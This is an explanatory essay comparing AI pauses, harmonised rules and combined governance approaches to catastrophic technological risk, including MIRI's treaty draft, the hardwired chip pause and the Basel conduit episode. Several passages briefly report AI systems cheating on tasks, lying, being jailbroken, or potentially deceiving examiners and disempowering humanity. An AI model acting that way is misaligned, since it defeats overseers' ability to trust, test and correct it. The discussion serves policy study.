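# Alternatives to Pausing Technology or Harmonising Rules Alone as Responses to Catastrophic Risk

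## The argument that neither a pause nor common rules is enough

Technology-driven catastrophic risk is the chance that a technology causes harm that threatens a large share of humanity, or civilisation itself. Experts argued over such risks well before artificial intelligence (AI) became the main example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes three cases spanning about forty years: the first recombinant DNA experiments, in which biologists moved genes between organisms; "gain-of-function" work meant to make lethal influenza viruses spread among mammals; and particle collisions that a few experts feared could start a process that would destroy the Earth. In each case, some specialists thought the danger was real, others thought it was remote or impossible, and nobody could reliably quantify it in advance.

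Two common responses to catastrophic risk are a pause and regulatory harmonisation. A pause halts a defined kind of research, development or deployment for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Biologists paused recombinant DNA work in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. Regulatory harmonisation makes different countries' rules the same or nearly the same. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places the same duties on online platforms in every member state.

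Some writers think that neither pausing technology nor harmonising rules is enough. They favour combining agreed goals or values, institutions that act on them, and continued innovation under some form of control. Theodoros Evgeniou and Ludo Van der Heyden, two professors at the business school INSEAD, made a short but incomplete case for this approach in a 2023 essay.

### The Collingridge dilemma

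A problem of timing underlies the debate over pauses and rules. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

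People learn a technology's effects late because those effects depend on what they build with it, how widely they use it and how they rearrange their lives around it. The technology also becomes harder to control as it spreads, because it gains owners, workers and customers who want things to stay as they are. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to limit their emissions. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that these chemicals deplete the ozone layer. Law is also slow to change, even when nobody resists it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with what lawyers call the pacing problem, the built-in inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

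Neither of those cases ended in failure, though. Controls on car exhaust caught up with the problem. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with ozone depletion, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge never claimed his dilemma was insurmountable. He advised societies to favour decisions they can reverse. In practice, that means keeping several technical options alive, avoiding very large plants with high fixed costs, and choosing designs in which mistakes are quick to notice and cheap to undo.

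But trial and error works only when people survive the errors. Even with ordinary pollution, *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late but effective regulation as a success only if nature can withstand the delay without suddenly collapsing. Nobody can rely on that when the risk is catastrophic.

Competition makes the dilemma worse. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as saying that rivalry between firms, states or regional blocs narrows the range of options, because everyone works to perfect the same design and stops looking at others. Better foresight would not help much with a bleaker possibility described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), that AI developers under competitive pressure might discover a danger and release the system anyway, much as tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes after their own research had shown that smoking causes cancer.

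The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, so that plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Nobody knew much about the dangers of recombinant DNA, but a moratorium was feasible because public funders controlled the money and the researchers formed a small, tightly connected community. Nuclear engineers cannot calculate every path to an accident, but they work in a limited number of plants and can build in multiple layers of backup. The article places AI among the weakly defined technologies, for which both conditions are poor. The term "AI" covers many activities, and a small change of method can put a developer outside a rule's scope.

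Later work supports the point about knowledge. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of the dilemma, since its risks are hard to forecast until firms have deployed the systems at scale. Control may have become easier. According to Chesterman, a small number of private companies now make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time. A government that wants to monitor AI development would find a few large companies easier to watch than a whole field of research.

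The dilemma makes both simple responses difficult. Supporters of an early pause have to persuade others before the evidence is available. Negotiators of common rules tend to start late, when they have to overcome entrenched interests in every country at once.

### Evgeniou and Van der Heyden's argument

Evgeniou and Van der Heyden wrote *Does tech harmonisation strike the right chord?* (2023) a few months after an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI development. Italy had blocked ChatGPT, and the United States had barred chipmakers from selling advanced chips to China. Others wanted countries to act together. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why the world must collaborate on tech governance* (2023) is typical of the appeals that Evgeniou and Van der Heyden criticise, although it too calls for a "shared agenda", so its position is closer to theirs than their criticism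 suggests.

The argument begins with the idea that regulations are a means to an end, so it makes sense to agree on the end before choosing the means. The first version of the essay, INSEAD Knowledge's *Without Shared Values and Goals, Tech Regulations Won't Work*, describes starting with the rules as "going about it backwards".

They then argue that a country can copy the wording of another's rule more easily than its purpose, because officials and firms in a different culture will apply the text in their own way, and lobbyists everywhere will push for terms that suit their clients. Compliance then becomes a matter of lawyers meeting the letter of the rule while defeating its spirit. They give the example of prudential regulation, such as the Basel rules, which is supposed to keep banks stable. They point out that some bankers keep finding creative ways to raise their gains while hiding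 the risks, and cite the 2008 financial crisis and the collapses of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse.

States can do the same on a larger scale. A country might adopt its partners' rules to attract trade and investment, then drop them once it is large and influential enough. By then its partners depend on it, and it can use that dependence against them. In the most alarming version, AI systems serve as Trojan horses. On this view, global harmonisation is therefore dangerous as well as illusory.

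They therefore reverse the usual order and propose that governments, led by the United States and China with the EU perhaps as go-between, first agree on goals and values. Goals determine what the rules are for, and values drive the behaviour of both regulators and those they regulate. Governments would reach this agreement through a new global organisation for technology or a new UN agency. People who believe in a rule's aim will follow it more willingly, and regulators can then trust them more. They conclude that the answer to a technological catastrophe is "neither a pause in technological innovation nor regulatory harmonisation in isolation".

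### How well the argument holds

The prediction about states is the easiest part of the argument to check, and as written it fits the evidence poorly. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, about 80 per cent of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. The countries that withdrew were often losing power relative to others. Rising countries had a reason to stay, because they could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. About half of the countries that left eventually returned.

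That is close to the opposite of defecting when strong, but it does not refute the essay. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that a country was more likely to leave when its preferences had drifted away from those of the other members, which is roughly what Evgeniou and Van der Heyden fear from a lack of shared goals. A powerful state can also remain a member while quietly ignoring what it signed, which a count of exits would not show.

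The banking example gives the argument less support than it needs. Silicon Valley Bank was an American bank under American supervision, so its failure did not come from one country misreading the spirit of another's rules. The bankers and their regulators did not obviously disagree about the goal either, since hardly anyone wants a bank to fail. The bankers had a private reason to take risks and a way to hide them, and agreement on values at the top would leave both in place.

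Switzerland is the essay's model of effective regulation. According to the essay, the federal government leaves most regulatory authority to the cantons, and people obey the rules because neighbours share goals and values more easily. If that is right, the example supports making rules locally. It does not support the hope of sharing values across the whole world, because it suggests that people share fewer values the farther apart they live.

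The Swiss example is also less decentralised than it looks. Under the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), the Confederation makes the law on nuclear energy and on the use of genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms. It also writes the environmental rules, which the cantons mostly carry out. The cantons have wide discretion in carrying out federal law and can agree specific goals with the federal government. For hazardous technology, this combination of common rules and local implementation is sensible, but it closely resembles harmonisation.

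The essay barely discusses pauses. It mentions that prominent people want one and rejects the idea in its conclusion, but gives no argument against it. It could have used Collingridge's dilemma, but would then have had to explain why recombinant DNA went differently.

They also don't explain how rivals would come to agree, which is the hardest step. Their earlier INSEAD Knowledge article, *‘Tech for Good’ Needs a ‘Good Tech’ Approach*, recommended a method called Fair Process: clear purposes and rules, consistent treatment, listening without punishing people for what they say, willingness to change one's mind on new evidence, and a culture of truth-seeking. The method comes from research on companies and their leaders. Someone at the top of a company can insist on it, but nobody can do so between Washington and Beijing. Even in companies it can go wrong. Google's AI ethics board, an example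 they give, fell apart barely a week after the company set it up, amid doubts about its membership and mandate.

A new organisation would not obviously help. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden complain that states use the UN to further their own goals, but do not explain why those states would behave better in a new organisation. Chesterman reports that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had no interest in an ambitious new body and no money for one. He argues that major institutions tend to emerge from disasters, as the League of Nations did after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden want the world to act before the disaster. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments sometimes move quickly, but there are few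 such examples.

Chesterman also notes that Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, writes "we" more than 400 times in a book on the subject. He objects that saying why "we" need global governance does not explain why the states and companies that hold the power would create it. This objection fits the essay well too.

Even allies that share values may fail to agree on rules. The United States and the EU built their Trade and Technology Council on aligned values and regulatory autonomy, but the European Policy Centre found no increase in agreement on sensitive subjects such as platform regulation and data governance. A fortnight before the INSEAD essay, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, made a similar plea in *Bridging the AI Regulation Gap* (2023). He too expected no voluntary pause and wanted a framework based on shared values, but only between America and Europe. That aim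 is more attainable, but it leaves out China. In Princeton CITP's *Paris AI Action Summit 2025*, a collection of scholars' reactions to the summit, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that countries have different values and objects to the American habit of judging every country's rules from an American perspective. If agreement on values is this scarce, a plan that requires it before anything else can happen is unlikely to succeed.

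Lastly, refusing to pause means that innovation continues, but the paper never specifies which innovation. It only lists innovation among the possible values, alongside privacy and safety.

### The wider family of proposals

Other combined approaches try to fill these gaps. They differ a great deal in detail, but they share three parts.

The agreed goals are often much narrower than shared values. Parties can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, which legal theorists call an incompletely theorised agreement. Chesterman's suggestions would suit such an agreement: a red line against AI that humans could not control or contain, and a minimum of transparency, so that people can always trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. A government could sign up to these whether it fears for its citizens or for its grip on power.

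Institutions then have to put the agreement into practice. Most designs borrow from existing bodies, but the usual models do different jobs. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, CERN pools the research of many countries in one laboratory, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science. Only the IAEA offers a model for verification, which means one party checking that another is keeping a commitment.

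As for innovation, some proposals steer it and others slow it. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping them, so that safeguards can keep up. (It is a policy, and has only its name in common with the lawyers' pacing problem.)

In principle, each part makes up for a weakness in the others. A goal is only a statement of intent if nobody checks compliance, inspectors need an agreed limit to check against, and a developer who slows down alone loses the lead to a rival who does not. It is harder to tell whether the parts support each other in practice, and that question applies equally to a pause alone, common rules alone or any mixture. Four tests make it possible to compare these options.

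1. **Does it lower the risk?** For rare disasters this is surprisingly hard to tell. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended and no catastrophe followed, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether the scientists had managed the danger well or had simply been lucky.
2. **Will rivals join?** A response that binds only the cautious may shift the dangerous work to someone less careful. The rivals include companies as well as states.
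3. **Can anyone detect a breach?** Bankers who moved risks off the balance sheet kept to the letter of their rules for years. A promise about software, which a developer can keep out of sight, is open to the same treatment.
4. **What benefits does it give up?** Chesterman cites the American moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the United States fell behind in the field. The loss from stopping useful work is real even when the caution turns out to have been justified.

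## What a pause would do and what it would cost

Evgeniou and Van der Heyden rejected a pause without saying which kind. Proposals for a pause differ in what they would stop, when the halt would end and who would enforce it, so an objection that rules out one proposal may hardly apply to another.

### From a six-month pause to an enforced ban

The mildest proposals would pause development for a fixed term. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 27,000 people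 had signed by early May 2023, but as *Against Coercion* (2026) notes, no pause followed.

Under the letter's proposals, developers and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Meanwhile, developers and policymakers would speed up work on governance: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general. The most famous call for a pause therefore combined it with other measures, and few advocates since have proposed only a halt.

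Other proposals would halt development until there is good reason to think it safe. In October 2025 the institute announced the Statement on Superintelligence under the heading *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right. People could sign because they feared for jobs, civil liberties, national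 security or human survival, which makes the statement a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement. It was also easier to agree on because it sets no technical limit and leaves out enforcement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to work out what enforcement would involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

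- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

Member governments would find existing chips, track new ones and keep any large group of them in monitored facilities. The cut-off for a large group is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also restrict research into more capable general AI, checking compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They would impose sanctions on violators and, if those failed, use more forceful ways to disrupt a project.

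Scher and his co-authors admit that the political will for this does not exist. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposes a smaller first step, in which governments build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI worldwide if they ever decide to. A government could support building it without believing that it should be used yet.

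### The case for halting

People who favour a long halt argue that AI abilities are advancing faster than alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Engineers shape a system's behaviour through training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at or how it will act in unfamiliar conditions. Alignment research may need decades to solve this, according to Barnett and Scher. The companies hope to surpass human abilities much sooner. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at easier problems. Users can get models to produce material that the developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie.

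Supporters of a pause also think the first serious error could be permanent, because an AI system able to disempower humanity would leave nobody in a position to correct it. No one can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability, so they would rather stop too early than too late. Waiting also makes governments' job harder, because once a dangerous model exists, they have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

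Supporters of a pause object that the combined approach does things in the wrong order. Licensing regimes and international projects take years to set up, and regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence any better than companies do. Protective technology might eventually outmatch attackers' tools but still arrive after them. In the meantime, chips spread, governments may start secret projects, and AI helps to build more AI. *AI Breakout Time* argues that if each new model speeds up the next, the final fifth of the way to a dangerous capability will take less time than the fifth before it. A pause that starts later therefore leaves less time to catch violations.

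The case for a pause does not require certainty about the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far beyond what any other industry may impose on the public. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but the field has no better numbers.

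The argument also depends on a halt lasting long enough to matter and on researchers completing the missing safety research in that time. Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

### Compute overhang

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. Many people concerned about catastrophic risk discuss their work on the forum, and all the participants thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one.

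One argument against a pause is that it creates a compute overhang. While developers are not training larger models, chipmakers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, every company can use these improvements at once. Capability then rises in one large jump instead of a series of small steps, which are safer because people can find and fix problems in weaker systems first.

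Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, better methods would make the same training run about 1.7 times as effective after six months and 243 times as effective after five years, not counting any improvement in chips. Overhang is therefore a fairly weak objection to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but a strong one to a long halt that lets research and chipmaking continue.

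A reader commenting on an analysis at AI Impacts, a research group, suggested that many technologies build up no overhang during a pause because their progress depends on research into the technology itself. The reader thought AI might be an exception, since its bottleneck may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

Advocates reply that a serious halt would restrict the inputs too. MIRI's draft therefore covers research, a step Scher and colleagues say they dislike. Without limits on research, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²² after little more than four years, and would escape monitoring. *Is a pause enforceable?* raises the same worry about every policy of this kind, that dangerous training runs may eventually become too small to police. The jump at the end happens only if everyone may use the accumulated hardware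 at once. Governments could lift the limits in stages, or begin again with one internationally monitored project, which MIRI suggests as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

Overhang can also weaken a pause before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries that both comply at first. Their stocks of computing power keep growing, so a country that decides to cheat can make the same progress in less time. The agreement holds only while the other country would have time to respond. MIRI's plan has this weakness because it leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would give the world much more warning, perhaps a decade or longer.

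### Losing ground to those who carry on

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most common political objection to a pause, in remarks reported by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues more broadly that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply, and that some do not want to. A voluntary pause by companies would mainly hold back the most safety-minded developers.

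MIRI accepts most of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They estimate that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before a third country caught up, which is why their draft is global.

The six-month figure may be too low, however. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American laboratories so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy proven methods, so an American slowdown would deprive them of some of that help. The estimate concerns a slowdown and longer delays before release, though, and would only partly apply to a complete stop. Chinese developers could still use existing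 American models to reach the level at which American development had stopped. After that, they would have no one ahead to learn from and would progress more slowly, but they could take the lead.

Export controls on chips are the obvious way to hold back a country that refuses to join a pause, but their record is mixed. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, within a year of the controls being tightened, China's chipmaker SMIC was producing chips of a kind they were meant to prevent. But those chips went into a phone, and supplying the largest AI data centres would be much harder.

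The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty would fail as well. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The paper attributes the restraint of most American allies to American military protection rather than the treaty. This is a fair warning against relying on a treaty alone, but four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is not obviously a failure, and MIRI's plan also relies on pressure from powerful states. An AI pause would be harder to sustain in one way, because it might fail if even one additional country broke it.

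### Knowing when to resume

A fixed term sets when a pause ends but does not ensure that anything will be safer by then. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the research group behind several well-known AI forecasts, is more ambitious than the 2023 letter but has a similar problem. As *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The plan's supporters want the benefits of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that they were "not exactly de-growthers". A five-year pause might be too short for the safety research, or too long for the agreement to hold.

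An open-ended halt has the opposite problem. The Statement on Superintelligence does not define "broad consensus" or explain how to measure public support, so supporters and opponents of AI could argue about both for years. MIRI gives more detailed conditions for ending a halt: an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, agreement that its methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the exact conditions remain open to debate. Researchers would also have to show, without building a superintelligence, that they can align one, and methods that work on weaker systems may not work on a superintelligence.

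Two ideas from the 2023 debate were meant to avoid this problem. A "surgical" pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last a little less than the cautious side's lead over its rivals. Researchers could study the most advanced safe systems, and the cautious side would stay ahead. But this requires knowing when the danger is near and how large the lead is. A "regulatory" pause would end once a competent agency was ready to examine new models. That condition is easy to recognise, but the pause does not help if an AI system can deceive its examiners or cause harm during the test.

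MIRI argues that leaders can always shorten a long halt if they find it unnecessary, but may be unable to extend a short one. This is reasonable if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes. It is less persuasive to anyone who thinks that safety research needs more advanced models to make progress, because a long halt would then delay the research it is meant to allow time for. Scher and colleagues respond that early AI systems doing research may be neither capable enough nor trustworthy enough to solve alignment for us.

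### Forgone benefits

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that during a halt on new models, people could go on using today's chatbots exactly as before, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to explore what these chatbots can do. But the world would give up whatever only a better model could achieve, possibly including cures for diseases that are killing people now.

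The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk such gains would justify in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, a society uses advanced AI for *T* years and then stops for good. While it uses AI, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a risk *δ* of extinction. Society chooses *T* to maximise

*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c₀e*^(*gT*)).

The first term is the probability of surviving. The second is the wellbeing, *u*, that a person gets from consumption that started at *c₀* and has grown for *T* years. Extinction counts as zero. The best time to stop is when another year of growth is worth exactly as much as another year of risk costs, which happens when

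*u*(*c*) / (*u′*(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times a year's consumption. He supposes that AI would bring 10 per cent growth a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is then 10, so society should keep using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

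How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number called *γ*.

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When *γ* is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people today are already fairly close to it, so in the same model even unlimited consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven risk. Many economists consider values of 2 or more realistic, which favours caution. But Jones also found that even these cautious societies would accept much more risk if AI greatly lengthened people's lives, because extra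 years do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does.

The model is a better guide to stopping permanently than to pausing, because it assumes that the annual risk never falls and so waiting cannot make the technology safer. If research during a pause halved the risk to 0.5 per cent a year, the optimal period of AI use under Jones's formula, with *γ* at 2, would be 11 years rather than four and a half. Consumption would triple over that period, and the total risk would be about 5 per cent. A pause that makes AI safer can therefore increase the benefits that people eventually get from it, although those who die during the pause would miss them.

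### The feasibility arguments of 2026

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, the Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explained it in a Mint op-ed, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, some with a particular model built into the circuits. As these became available, governments would phase out the older chips. Scientists could still use some training-capable chips in internationally supervised facilities.

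The plan relies on a very narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. It would also be hard to hide cheating that involved training a frontier model. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimated that OpenAI had needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. He added that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

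This largely answers the hardware side of the overhang objection, because training chips would not accumulate during the pause. It also preserves most of the benefits of existing AI. On rivalry, the researchers argue that the United States and China would face the same choice repeatedly, so a country that cheated might gain immediately but would probably be found out and lose the future benefits of the agreement. That meets the objection about losing ground if both countries join and can check on each other, but it does not explain why they would join. The researchers add that inspectors would first need a thorough count of existing chips, and that the tools for checking their use are still under development.

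The main weakness of a pause is still that training methods could improve. One estimate is that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Progress would probably slow once researchers could no longer test their ideas on large models, but it would have to slow a great deal for the pause to last that long. MIRI's proposal addresses this by restricting research, which would severely limit scientific freedom. The hardwired pause relies mostly on the limits built into chips to slow progress.

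Governments could act faster at home. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which regulators could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It presents the ban as a stopgap until better rules are ready. On its own, the ban would do nothing about foreign rivals or overhang.

None of these proposals includes a test for when to resume. A ten-year pause would allow more time for safety research than a six-month one, but both would end on a set date. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

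## What common rules achieve without common goals

A pause has to stop dangerous work everywhere at once, while harmonisation lets it continue under the same rules everywhere, so that nobody gains by moving it. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden thought harmonisation would fail unless governments first agreed on what the rules were for. Their main example was banking, where economists have since worked out in detail how banks got around a common rule.

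### How common rules could reduce risk

The main purpose of harmonisation is to prevent regulatory arbitrage, arranging an activity so that it falls under the least demanding rules available. A company can do this by moving abroad or by changing the legal form of what it does. Suppose a safety rule costs a laboratory $50 million a year and a neighbouring country has no such rule. The laboratory will be tempted to move if relocating costs less than it would save. Governments know this, so each has a reason to keep its rules slightly looser than its neighbour's. If both countries have the same rule, moving saves nothing and neither government loses business by being strict.

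Arbitrage is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. Lax factory rules mostly harm a country's own workers, but a country that attracts a dangerous laboratory gets all the jobs and taxes while sharing the danger with everyone else. It will therefore accept more danger than the rest of the world would want.

Common rules also save money, because a company can test a product once and sell it in many countries. Regulators can learn from each other more easily because they measure the same things. Supporters have claimed much more. INSEAD Knowledge mentions the hope that harmonisation promotes world peace by making countries depend on each other.

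Governments don't need to share values to gain these benefits, but the common rule must be strict enough to reduce the danger. If every country adopts the same weak rule, the danger remains even though arbitrage disappears.

Countries can arrive at common rules in several ways. The most obvious is to write identical ones. Another is mutual recognition, in which each country keeps its own rules but accepts products that another has approved. In 1979, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur merely because it was weaker than German law required. Mutual recognition is easier to negotiate than identical rules, and it is tolerable for products like liqueur, but it exposes every country to the least careful approval process in the group, which is too dangerous when the products are engineered viruses.

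EU rules can spread without negotiation when companies adopt them worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. It depends on companies wanting to stay in the European market, where they have to follow EU rules, and finding it cheaper to make one version for everyone than a separate one for Europe. Apple, for example, changed the charging socket on its new iPhones everywhere in 2023, after the EU had required a common charger.

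### How banks got around the Basel rules

In the 1980s, unpaid Latin American debts brought large American banks close to collapse. American politicians wanted banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The banks saw a chance to have the same requirement imposed on their foreign competitors.

A committee of banking supervisors from leading industrial countries drew up the Basel Capital Accord of 1988. The accord was meant to make international banking more stable and to remove the unfair advantage some banks had from looser national rules, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. Virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it.

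The central rule was a simple ratio:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

Safer assets counted for less. A loan to an ordinary company counted in full, so a bank with $100 million of such loans needed $8 million of capital. In the text of the accord, published by the BIS, the drafters warned that capital ratios "judged in isolation" could mislead, because the quality of a bank's assets and the amount it had set aside for bad ones also mattered.

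Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, examined one way banks met their required capital ratio while keeping the risk. A bank would set up a separate company called a conduit, which bought loans and securities that typically had three to five years to run. The conduit paid for them by borrowing from outside investors, mostly money market funds, for 30 days or less, and it repaid each debt with new borrowing. The assets were no longer on the bank's balance sheet, but the bank guaranteed that the investors would get their money back.

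The capital requirement depended on the wording of the guarantee. If a bank promised to pay whatever happened to the assets, regulators treated the bank as though it still held them. Most banks instead promised to pay as long as the assets were not in default. Their contracts defined default by a measure that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on payments, so the investors' 30-day loans almost always fell due before the assets counted as in default. This second promise, known as a liquidity guarantee, protected investors almost as well as the first but required at most a tenth as much capital. The $8 million that supported $100 million of loans on the balance sheet could therefore support $1 billion in a conduit.

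The debt issued by conduits doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and lenders to conduits became alarmed. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight loans rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December the conduits' debt had fallen to $833 billion. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5 per cent of the July debt had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues put at between $68 billion and $204 billion, depending on how much value the assets had lost.

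The evidence suggests that saving capital was an important reason banks used conduits, though they could have had others. Banks with less equity for their size issued more debt with liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found no such pattern for debt whose guarantees did not reduce the capital requirement.

### A bad rule or a lack of shared goals

The best evidence that the rule was badly designed comes from Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow guarantees that reduced capital requirements in this way. Acharya and colleagues note that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. These banks worked under the same international accord as the others and presumably had as strong a profit motive.

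The timing in the United States supports the same conclusion. Growth in conduits stalled in 2001, when regulators considered requiring more capital for the guarantees. The energy company Enron had just failed after using similar structures to hide its borrowing. In 2004 regulators decided against a large increase, and growth resumed. Bankers were responding to how much capital they had to hold against the risks they took, and regulators could change that amount without changing anyone's values.

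Goals may explain more about the regulators' behaviour. They had seen what happened at Enron and still made the exemption permanent. Perhaps they misjudged the danger, or valued their banks' profits above stability. The accord was supposed to serve both stability and fair competition, and a regulator that closed the loophole alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. An agreement that stability came first might have helped. That is a much narrower agreement than the shared goals and values Evgeniou and Van der Heyden call for, and regulators would still have had to write a better rule.

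The comparison is limited to two countries, and stopping conduits did not make Spanish banking safe. Spain's savings banks later needed a rescue because of property loans on their own books.

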